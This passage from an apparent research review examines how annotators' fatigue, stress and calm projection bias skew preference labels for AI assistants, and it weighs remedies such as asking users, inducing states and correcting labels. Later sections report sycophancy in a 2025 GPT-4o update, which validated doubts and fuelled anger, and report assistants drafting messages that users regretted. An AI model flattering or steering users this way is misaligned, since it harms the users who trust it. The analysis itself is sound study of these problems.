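Annotators are not always calm themselves. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) reports interviews with people who had tagged misogynistic tweets. One worker said that on some days they might think "I hate how sensitive the whole world is today" and mark a tweet as not hateful. This is one person's account of their own behaviour, so it doesn't show how often mood changed a label.

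Some labelling records show changes over time that look like fatigue. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first of seven main batches to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear increase for two of the three students.

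Abdulmumin and colleagues see the longer runs as a sign that the students were labelling without much attention. They found that neither working speed nor the difficulty of the tweets explained the fall in agreement. But they did not measure fatigue, and the runs are not especially long. If the tweets came in random order, with the same proportions of positive, negative and neutral labels as the final dataset, even a fully attentive annotator would produce runs averaging about 1.6 labels. A modest shift towards one label would lengthen them.

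Scheduling was the best predictor of agreement. When all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, agreement was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Later batches were more spread out, partly because they coincided with deadlines and the end of the semester. The students might therefore have been tired or busy with other work, or their standards might have drifted apart.

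*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a master's dissertation, presents a system that assigns work according to annotators' mood and fatigue as well as their past accuracy. The system reduced errors in tests with simulated annotators, who were assumed to be less accurate when fatigued. The results therefore show what a developer could gain if fatigue has that effect, but they are not evidence that it does.

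Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that strain could also push labels in a particular direction. They hypothesize, without data, that annotators under sustained stress, for example from reading about abuse and self-harm, come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional validation. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, and little is known publicly about people who compare assistants' replies.

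Their model shows how a small effect could grow. Suppose that 20% of labels come from strained annotators, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating reply. If the choice would otherwise be even, the validating reply now wins 53% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it about 0.12 higher. Training then multiplies the odds of the assistant producing that reply by:

exp(0.12 / λ)

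Here λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the assistant close to its earlier version. With λ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3. All these inputs are illustrative.

Annotators who share an employer and a schedule may be strained at the same time, which makes their labels less independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent annotators.

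A tired or strained annotator doesn't thereby understand a distressed user. In Nordgren's experiments, being tired made students more compassionate towards a tired mother, but being hungry did not. The projection formula gives a similar result if we replace the annotator's calm preference with their tired one:

predicted D = (1 − a) × D when furious + a × D when tired

Suppose tiredness makes annotators prefer the shorter reply. In the quarrel, where A is shorter, a tired annotator would move closer to the furious user's preference without understanding her any better. If a customer furious at a phone company wanted a detailed letter of complaint, the same annotator would lean towards a short reply and move further from the customer's preference. Likewise, a strained annotator who always favours validation would choose correctly for users who want to be heard but not for those who want a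 plan.

### A proposed experiment

The experiment proposed below is meant to separate these explanations. As of late 2026, no published study of AI responses appears to have used this design.

The researchers would recruit people who have just had an upsetting experience, such as a quarrel or a break-up, and calm people who have an everyday problem. Each person would rate the strength of their emotions, write to an assistant about the problem, and choose between pairs of replies. Some pairs would appear twice, to measure how consistent the person is. Several days later, once the upset people had calmed down, everyone would say which reply they would now prefer to have received.

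On an earlier day, while calm, the annotators would say which replies to similar messages they themselves prefer. The researchers would then randomly assign them to watch either a neutral film or one that makes them mildly angry or upset, to match the users they will read about. Half of each group would see only the user's message, and the other half would also see background the user had supplied. All the annotators would predict both of the user's choices and earn money for correct predictions.

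The explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Direction of errors | Where errors are largest | What reduces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy gap | Towards the annotator's own calm preference | Upset users' choices at the time | Putting the annotator in a similar state |
| Missing context | No particular direction | Messages that leave most unsaid | Background from the user |
| Random noise | Both directions, cancelling out | No particular place | Averaging more annotators |
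| Taking part | No particular direction | Choices at the time, by calm and upset users alike | Nothing varied here |
| Demographic distance | Towards the preferences of the annotator's own group | Users from other groups | More similar annotators |
| Instructions or guidelines | Towards whatever they reward | Users who want something else | Asking for a prediction |

Role-play cannot affect the result, because the users' emotions are real. A guideline should also have little influence, because every annotator is paid to predict. Adding a group that works from a guideline would show how much it changes the ratings.

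The quarrel shows what an empathy gap would look like in these data. Suppose a = 0.5, the annotators share the user's tastes, and the film raises their own D from −1 to +0.5. The projection formula then gives these predictions.

| | Predicted D at midnight (true value +2) | Predicted D when calm (true value −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Calm annotators | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Mildly angry annotators | +1.25 | −0.25 |

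Mild anger in the annotators halves their error about what the user wants at midnight, from 1.5 to 0.75. It also creates an error of 0.75 about what she will want when calm, because the annotators now have a hot-to-cold gap.

This can rule out sensible caution as another explanation. Annotators who can't tell how angry a user is might predict something moderate to be safe, which would also make them underestimate the effect of anger. But their caution should not depend on which film they watched, so if the annotators' own anger moves both predictions towards A, caution cannot explain that shift.

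The film might also help just by reminding annotators what anger is like. To check this, the researchers could give another group a written reminder instead of the film. They could also test a group of tired annotators to see whether any discomfort has the same effect.

The experiment would need a fairly large number of annotators. In the example, calm annotators would predict that the user chooses A at midnight in 62% of cases, and mildly angry annotators would predict it in 78%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 130 independent predictions per group. With a = 0.3, the shares are 75% and 82%, and the required number rises to about 470 per group. Several predictions from one annotator provide less information than the same number from different people.

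The users' part of the experiment looks practical, since *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) asked people about a chatbot session on the day and again seven days later. Among those who had talked to the chatbot, 61.7% reported a sudden insight on the day, and 55.7% of those who responded a week later did. However, people who are still very upset may be less willing to come back, and losing them would make the change between hot and calm choices look smaller.

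Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing annotators' ratings under neutral conditions and induced stress, which is close to the annotators' part of the experiment. This would show whether stress changes the labels, but not whether it makes them more accurate, because that requires comparing them with users' own choices. They also warn that such studies need ethical review because they risk retraumatizing people. That risk is a reason to keep the annotators' anger mild, but a film that is too mild may leave their own preferences unchanged. The experiment could then show that annotators underestimate the effect of anger, but not whether they do so because they are calm.

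## What narrows the gap

If an empathy gap causes part of the disagreement between annotators and users, a developer could try to improve annotators' predictions, hire different raters, ask the users themselves, or adjust the labels afterwards. Researchers have tested several of these remedies on couples, students and buyer's agents, but rarely on people comparing an assistant's replies, so applying each result to preference labels means assuming that it holds there too.

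### Imagining oneself in the user's place

The easiest remedy is to ask annotators to imagine themselves in the user's position, and most people expect this to work. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley described several tests of understanding other people to 336 online workers. About 68% predicted that people told to take the other person's perspective would score higher than people given no such instruction.

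The researchers ran 25 experiments with these tests and others, including reading emotions from faces, spotting fake smiles and predicting which activities a partner would enjoy. The instruction made participants try harder and take longer. It did not consistently improve accuracy and, if anything, slightly reduced it.

A likely reason is that people base what they imagine on what they already believe. An annotator who thinks furious people need calming down will probably still think so after imagining the user's evening. Dwelling on a mistaken belief can even do harm. In *Be Mindwise*, Epley describes a simulated negotiation over cod stocks, in which each participant represented a fishing group and everyone would lose if the groups overfished. Participants who first considered what the other groups would think fair became more distrustful and more selfish.

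Upset users might be a more promising case. Eyal and colleagues point out that when two people want different things, relying less on your own view brings you closer to the other person's, even if you don't understand them any better. They also tested other kinds of cases because greater accuracy in these would not prove insight, though a developer would still welcome it. In the quarrel, an annotator whose *a* fell from 0.5 to 0.3 would predict a D of +1.1 instead of +0.5.

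The instruction probably does not lower *a* by that much, or at all. In nine comparisons, Eyal and colleagues measured how far people's predictions differed from their own answers. The instruction increased this distance by 0.12 standard deviations on average, which could easily be chance. Under the dual judgment model, this may be because annotators already imagine themselves as furious, and their error comes from imagining it badly.

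The wording of guidelines may matter too. In *Different faces of empathy* (2020), Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer showed people videos of others describing upsetting experiences, and compared viewers' ratings of the speakers' emotions with the speakers' own. Viewers became less accurate when the researchers drew their attention to how they would have reacted in the speaker's place. Asking annotators "How would you feel?" could therefore be worse than giving them no guideline, at least for recognising emotions.

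Another option is to ask annotators about a group. Van Boven and colleagues cite research in which people thought more about inner feelings when predicting what one person would do, and more about social norms when predicting what many would do. Asking what share of furious users would choose A might make annotators rely less on faulty self-predictions, though their ideas about what is normal could be just as wrong.

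### Asking instead of guessing

Asking partners about their views did improve accuracy in the last of the 25 experiments. One member of each of 104 couples predicted, on a seven-point scale, how far the other agreed with 20 statements, such as "Our family is too heavily in debt today". Some used whatever strategy they liked. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, and the rest spent five minutes asking their partner about some or all of the statements.

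| Strategy | Average error, in points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought they had right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own choice | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asking about all of them | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking about all the statements cut the average error by 40%. People who asked about half of them improved only on that half, partly because the researchers had chosen statements whose answers were unrelated to one another. Similarly, an annotator who learns that a user wants to vent might still have little idea whether the user would mind a long reply.

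The last column shows that everyone was far too confident, and that people who had asked their partners rated their own performance only slightly higher than people who had not. Developers who ask annotators how sure they are should therefore treat the answers with caution.

Epley once guessed wrong about what his wife would want. He bought her a day as an animal handler at an aquarium because she loved dolphins, but she returned the gift. She had given birth two months earlier and was too short of sleep to want to squeeze into a wetsuit and hold fish. Epley knew her lasting tastes well but overlooked her current state, and an annotator might overlook a user's state in the same way.

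An annotator can't question the user, but a developer could have the assistant ask during the conversation whether the user wants to talk or wants a plan. The annotator could then see the answer before comparing replies. This would supply information about the user's goals, which the three annotators in the *AttuneBench* pilot were poor at identifying.

People report what they want more reliably than why they want it. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compares when people chose to use AI for writing with the reasons they gave. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, although it had almost no relation to their choices. The effort a task required had the strongest relation (a correlation of about 0.6), but they ranked it lower. They also mentioned urgency in 66% of their reflections afterwards, compared with 20% of the justifications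 they gave at the time. A developer would do better to show a user two replies and record her choice than to ask which qualities matter to her.

### A taste of the state

A developer could put annotators into a mild version of the user's state instead of describing it to them. In the dual judgment model, annotators start by predicting how they themselves would react, and this should improve that prediction.

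The clearest measure of the benefit comes from buyer's agents who received a mug of their own. According to Van Boven and colleagues, these agents thought they would want $5.91 to sell it, while agents without a mug said $5.06. The agents with mugs also offered more for other people's mugs ($6.24 against $5.36) and made higher profits. Actual owners had wanted about $7.10, so having a mug closed very roughly 40% of the gap between what agents thought they would want and what owners did want. The gap may not have closed further because agents could not sell their mugs and so never faced losing them.

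Films that aroused mild fear and anger helped students predict their own embarrassment. The difficulty for annotators is matching their own state to the user's. Nordgren's hungry students were no more compassionate than usual towards a tired mother, so an annotator would need a different preparation for each kind of message, which would be impractical for a mixed batch.

Briefly experiencing a situation can also mislead people. Van Boven and colleagues describe research in which people who simulated a disability such as blindness then felt more sympathy for disabled people and liked them more, but thought them less competent. A blindfold gives someone an idea of becoming blind, when everything is new and difficult, but not of living with blindness after years of adapting.

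Annotators could make the same mistake about lasting conditions. After holding a hand in cold water, an annotator might expect a user with chronic pain to want sympathy first, but the user may have had the pain for ten years and want a quick answer about a prescription. Briefly putting annotators in a similar state seems better suited to judging users whose feelings are new, like the one who has just quarrelled with her sister.

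### Raters who have been through it

A developer might choose annotators with relevant experience, such as widowed people for messages about grief, instead of inducing emotions. In four studies with 803 participants, Israelashvili and colleagues found that similar experience made people worse at recognising emotions, although they had expected it to help.

In the first study's videos, young women talked about subjects such as signs that a partner was cheating and a fight with a parent. Viewers more familiar with the experience judged less accurately how strongly the speaker had felt anger, sadness, worry and seven other emotions. In the fourth study, viewers who had been through something similar became more distressed, which partly explained their lower accuracy. Researchers can't randomly assign past experiences, so these viewers may have differed from the others in other ways. The viewers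 also judged feelings rather than replies, and an annotator who misjudges a feeling may still choose the right reply.

The same pattern appears in the study of new mothers who felt they understood other new mothers but read them no more accurately. Israelashvili and colleagues caution that this study was fairly small. Experience may also affect sympathy. Ruttan and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who have endured a hardship can judge others harshly for struggling with it. An annotator who got through a divorce without help might prefer a brisk reply for a user who is not coping with one.

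Epley describes a case from 2010, when the United States was considering whether to let gay and lesbian soldiers serve openly. More than 1,100 retired officers signed a letter warning, from long experience of military life, that the change would eventually break the volunteer force. The Pentagon instead surveyed about 115,000 serving soldiers, and 70% expected no effect or a good one. A study a year after the change found little effect. The officers may have had political reasons for their letter, so it can't be treated purely as a failed prediction, but their own service clearly did not make them reliable spokesmen for soldiers.

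Annotators gain a different kind of experience by reading one upset message after another. In a study by Campbell and colleagues, summarised by Van Boven and colleagues, some people copied out a mildly funny joke five times and others copied it once. Those who copied it five times found it less amusing, and also expected people hearing it for the first time to be less amused. The researchers found similar effects with shocking pictures, motorcycle stunts and vacuum cleaner noise.

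This result could apply to the replies as much as to the messages. An annotator who has read "That sounds really painful" two hundred times this week may find it empty, while the user is reading it for the first time, about her own sister. The annotator would then mark down the reply that acknowledges her anger, even after judging that anger correctly. Shorter shifts or a mix of topics might help, though no experiment appears to have tested either on preference labels.

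### Feedback on predictions

People get plenty of practice at predicting others in everyday life but seldom get a clear record of their errors. By college age, they have asked for help and been asked for it many times. Yet Van Boven and colleagues report that people still underestimate how willing others are to help, sometimes by as much as half.

Clear feedback can correct a specific error. In the experiment with repeated offers, each buyer's agent made four offers for the same kind of object, each to a different randomly chosen owner, and found out at once whether the owner had accepted. Agents' offers rose while owners' prices stayed about the same. When the researchers then opened a second market, in which owners had a different object of similar value, agents' first offers were as low as they had been at the start of the first market.

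Van Boven and colleagues conclude that agents had learned what to offer but not why owners wanted so much. A developer would therefore have to give annotators feedback on each kind of message separately. Annotators who learn that customers angry about a double charge want the refund first may go back to guessing when the next batch is about break-ups.

Such feedback also requires users' own choices as the right answers. A developer could mix a few messages with known choices into each batch and tell annotators afterwards what the user had picked. One user's choice is noisy feedback, because the same person might choose differently on another attempt. Telling annotators, for example, that 80 of 100 furious users had preferred the reply without a plan would be more informative.

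### Clinicians as raters

Developers have turned to professionals for the most serious messages. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. These clinicians wrote ideal responses, advised on guidelines and rated the safety of responses from different models. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and found fewer undesirable ones from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o.

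| Subject of the conversation | Responses reviewed | Reduction in undesirable responses | Share of weekly users showing signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% | 0.07% (psychosis or mania) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 0.15% |
| Emotional reliance on the assistant | 507 | 42% | 0.15% |

The clinicians reached the same verdict on a response 71–77% of the time. How good that is depends on how often they called responses desirable. If two clinicians each did so at random half the time, they would agree in 50% of cases, and 71–77% would be about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If each did so at random 80% of the time, they would agree in 68% of cases, and 71–77% would be at most 28% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

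Clinicians may recognise a dangerous state that a lay annotator would miss. But they were judging whether a response was desirable, which is closer to the user's interests than to either of the user's own standards. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model response says plainly that no aircraft can do this and offers ways to calm down. The user might well have preferred a response that affirmed the belief. A clinician who approves of the response has not mispredicted that preference, because clinicians were not asked to predict it.

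Clinical training does little to settle the quarrel between the sisters, because no clinical guideline covers whether a furious but healthy person should get acknowledgement or a plan. Clinicians also judge the case in the same calm state as other annotators.

Clinicians who rate a single response may also see too little of the conversation. In a later post on recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI describes signs of risk that become clear only over time, because they are spread over many messages or buried in ordinary ones. This work focuses on self-harm and harm to others, so it too does not address everyday anger and exhaustion.

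### Language models as raters

A language model has no body, so it has no passing bodily states, such as hunger or fatigue, to project onto a user. But training on annotators' labels may still give it their bias.

Models have done best at detecting behaviours defined for them. Chi and colleagues compared two model raters with the average of their two clinically trained raters. For soothing, reframing and endorsement, agreement ranged from 0.63 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect. The two models agreed with each other slightly more, at 0.75 to 0.78. Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the models were better than the people, since averaging two people's ratings removes some of their noise. They also suspect that model raters may share blind spots with the models that write the replies.

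A developer can use a model that reliably detects endorsement to measure how often an assistant takes users' side, but not to learn whether a given user wanted that. Chi and colleagues therefore recommend combining several sources: users' ratings for how the support felt, trained raters for particular behaviours, and models to monitor those behaviours across many conversations.

In *UXBench* (2026), a model receives the earlier conversation, the user's latest message and the assistant's reply, and has to predict whether the user gave positive or negative feedback. The right answers come from users, so a model can't score well merely by agreeing with annotators. Other tasks focus on conversations in which users gave explicit negative feedback, including tests of whether a model can win back a dissatisfied user.

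Even a model trained on such data has only the text as evidence of the user's state. A user who has slept for three hours, or who is reading the reply in tears, may have typed a composed message. In the comparisons described earlier, models' accuracy at predicting individual users' ratings ranged from fairly good to almost none. A model that predicted users' feedback well would also reproduce any flaws in that feedback.

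### Ratings from the users themselves

With first-party ratings, no one has to predict what the user would prefer. If the furious user picks A, the label records her standard in the moment, but also whatever her anger made attractive. Developers have already seen the problems that training on momentary approval can cause.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reports that the new version was sycophantic, validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

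People in a small trial liked the new version, and OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. The experts' impressions were more reliable in this case, although none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy.

The episode does not isolate the effect of users' ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Its early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also did not report which of the people who approved of the update were upset. Still, the update fueled anger and pleased the people who tried it, which is what one would expect if some angry users reward replies that take their side.

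*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's assistant Claude, has more data on what users approve of. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own moral judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. Anthropic puts severe cases at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the domain. Severe cases were more common in conversations about relationships.

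Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 user-rated interactions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened.

| | Thumbs-up rate compared with average |
|---|---|
| Potential for any of the three harms | Higher |
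| User had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| User had adopted a moral judgment that was not their own | Much lower |
| User had acted against their own values | Much lower |

Some of the people in the last row resemble the user in the quarrel. In about 50 conversations that the researchers summarised, people had sent relatives, romantic interests or former partners messages that the assistant had drafted or coached. Many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Such a user might have given the draft a thumbs-up at midnight but rated it differently after her sister replied.

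The low ratings in the last two rows partly reflect how the researchers found these cases. They often identified harm by users' expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. Users who adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, so they had no reason to complain. For potential harm, the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. They may have approved of useful help that came with too much direction.

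Training a reward model to reward more than approval does not fully solve the problem either. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented prompts to test a reward model with Anthropic-style training to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. It sometimes scored the response with more disempowerment potential higher.

### Asking again later

Asking users to rate a response twice, once in the moment and again later, is the obvious way to find out whether their approval lasts. The second rating would capture how the user judges the response when calm, while the first would still show what she wanted at the time. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

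Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension to collect such pairs of ratings. It prompts the user for a rating after a conversation with an assistant, and again when they open an email that seems to be about the same subject. In the quarrel, the second prompt might appear when the user opens the sister's reply. The extension also shows the original conversation again, so the user should rely less on memory.

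The trial gives only weak evidence about what a second rating would show. Of the 182 conversations, 71 received a second rating. Trust fell by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, the only statistically reliable change among the five measures. If none of the five had really changed, and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 23% chance of at least one such result.

Participants' explanations also had little to do with calming down. They usually said they had checked or tried out an answer, or thought about it longer.

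People who answer the second time may also differ from those who don't. A user whose midnight message made the quarrel worse might avoid any reminder of it. If so, the later ratings would come mostly from users whose situations turned out well.

### Correcting the labels

The last remedy leaves annotators' judgments as they are and adjusts the numbers. In the projection-bias model, the preference implied by the labels is a weighted average of the furious user's D and the annotator's own calm D. Rearranging that average gives the quantity a developer wants:

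true hot difference = (label difference − a × calm difference) / (1 − a)

In the constructed example of the quarrel, the labels imply a difference of +0.5, and annotators asked for their own preference while calm give −1. If *a* is 0.5, the corrected value is (0.5 + 0.5) / 0.5 = 2, which is what the furious user wanted. If the developer wrongly takes *a* to be 0.6, the corrected value is (0.5 + 0.6) / 0.4 = 2.75.

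| Value of *a* the developer assumes | Corrected difference | Predicted share of furious users choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.14 | 76% |
| 0.4 | 1.50 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 88% |
| 0.6 | 2.75 | 94% |
| 0.7 | 4.00 | 98% |

The corrected value rises faster and faster as *a* increases because the formula divides by 1 − *a*. When *a* is close to 1, the labels contain almost no information about the furious user, and the correction magnifies noise along with the little information there is. At *a* = 0.5, the correction doubles any random error in the label difference. With 100 labels and 100 calm preferences, the corrected value of 2 would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.9, even if the developer knew *a* exactly.

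The published estimates of *a* are too imprecise to use, since they would put the corrected difference anywhere between 1.1 and 2.2. The labels can't provide a better estimate, because they combine the effects of the bias and the true preference.

A sample of users' own choices can supply one. Suppose that furious users choose between the same two replies while still furious, and 88% choose A, which corresponds to a D of +2. The developer can now calculate *a*:

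a = (true hot difference − label difference) / (true hot difference − calm difference) = (2 − 0.5) / (2 + 1) = 0.5

This value can be used to correct labels on other messages for which there is no user choice. The sample has to be fairly large. With 100 choices from furious users, 100 labels and 100 calm preferences, the 95% range for *a* would be about 0.32 to 0.68, and the corrected difference for a new message like this one could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.7. With 1,000 of each, the range for *a* would narrow to about 0.44 to 0.56, and the corrected difference to between 1.7 and 2.4.

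Applying *a* to other messages assumes that annotators misjudge every state equally, which Loewenstein and colleagues thought too restrictive. A value measured on angry users might be wrong for grieving or exhausted ones, so each group would need its own sample. The formula also assumes that annotators were trying to predict the user. If they were following a guideline that rewards practical advice, the correction would treat their compliance as bias and push the result too far towards A. A developer could check for both problems by holding back some of the users' choices and testing whether the corrected labels predict them better than the original labels do.

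A correction that passed this test would reproduce what the user would have chosen at midnight. If she would have chosen a reply calling her sister selfish, the corrected labels would favour that reply too. Estimating what she would want the next day requires a second sample, from users who have calmed down.
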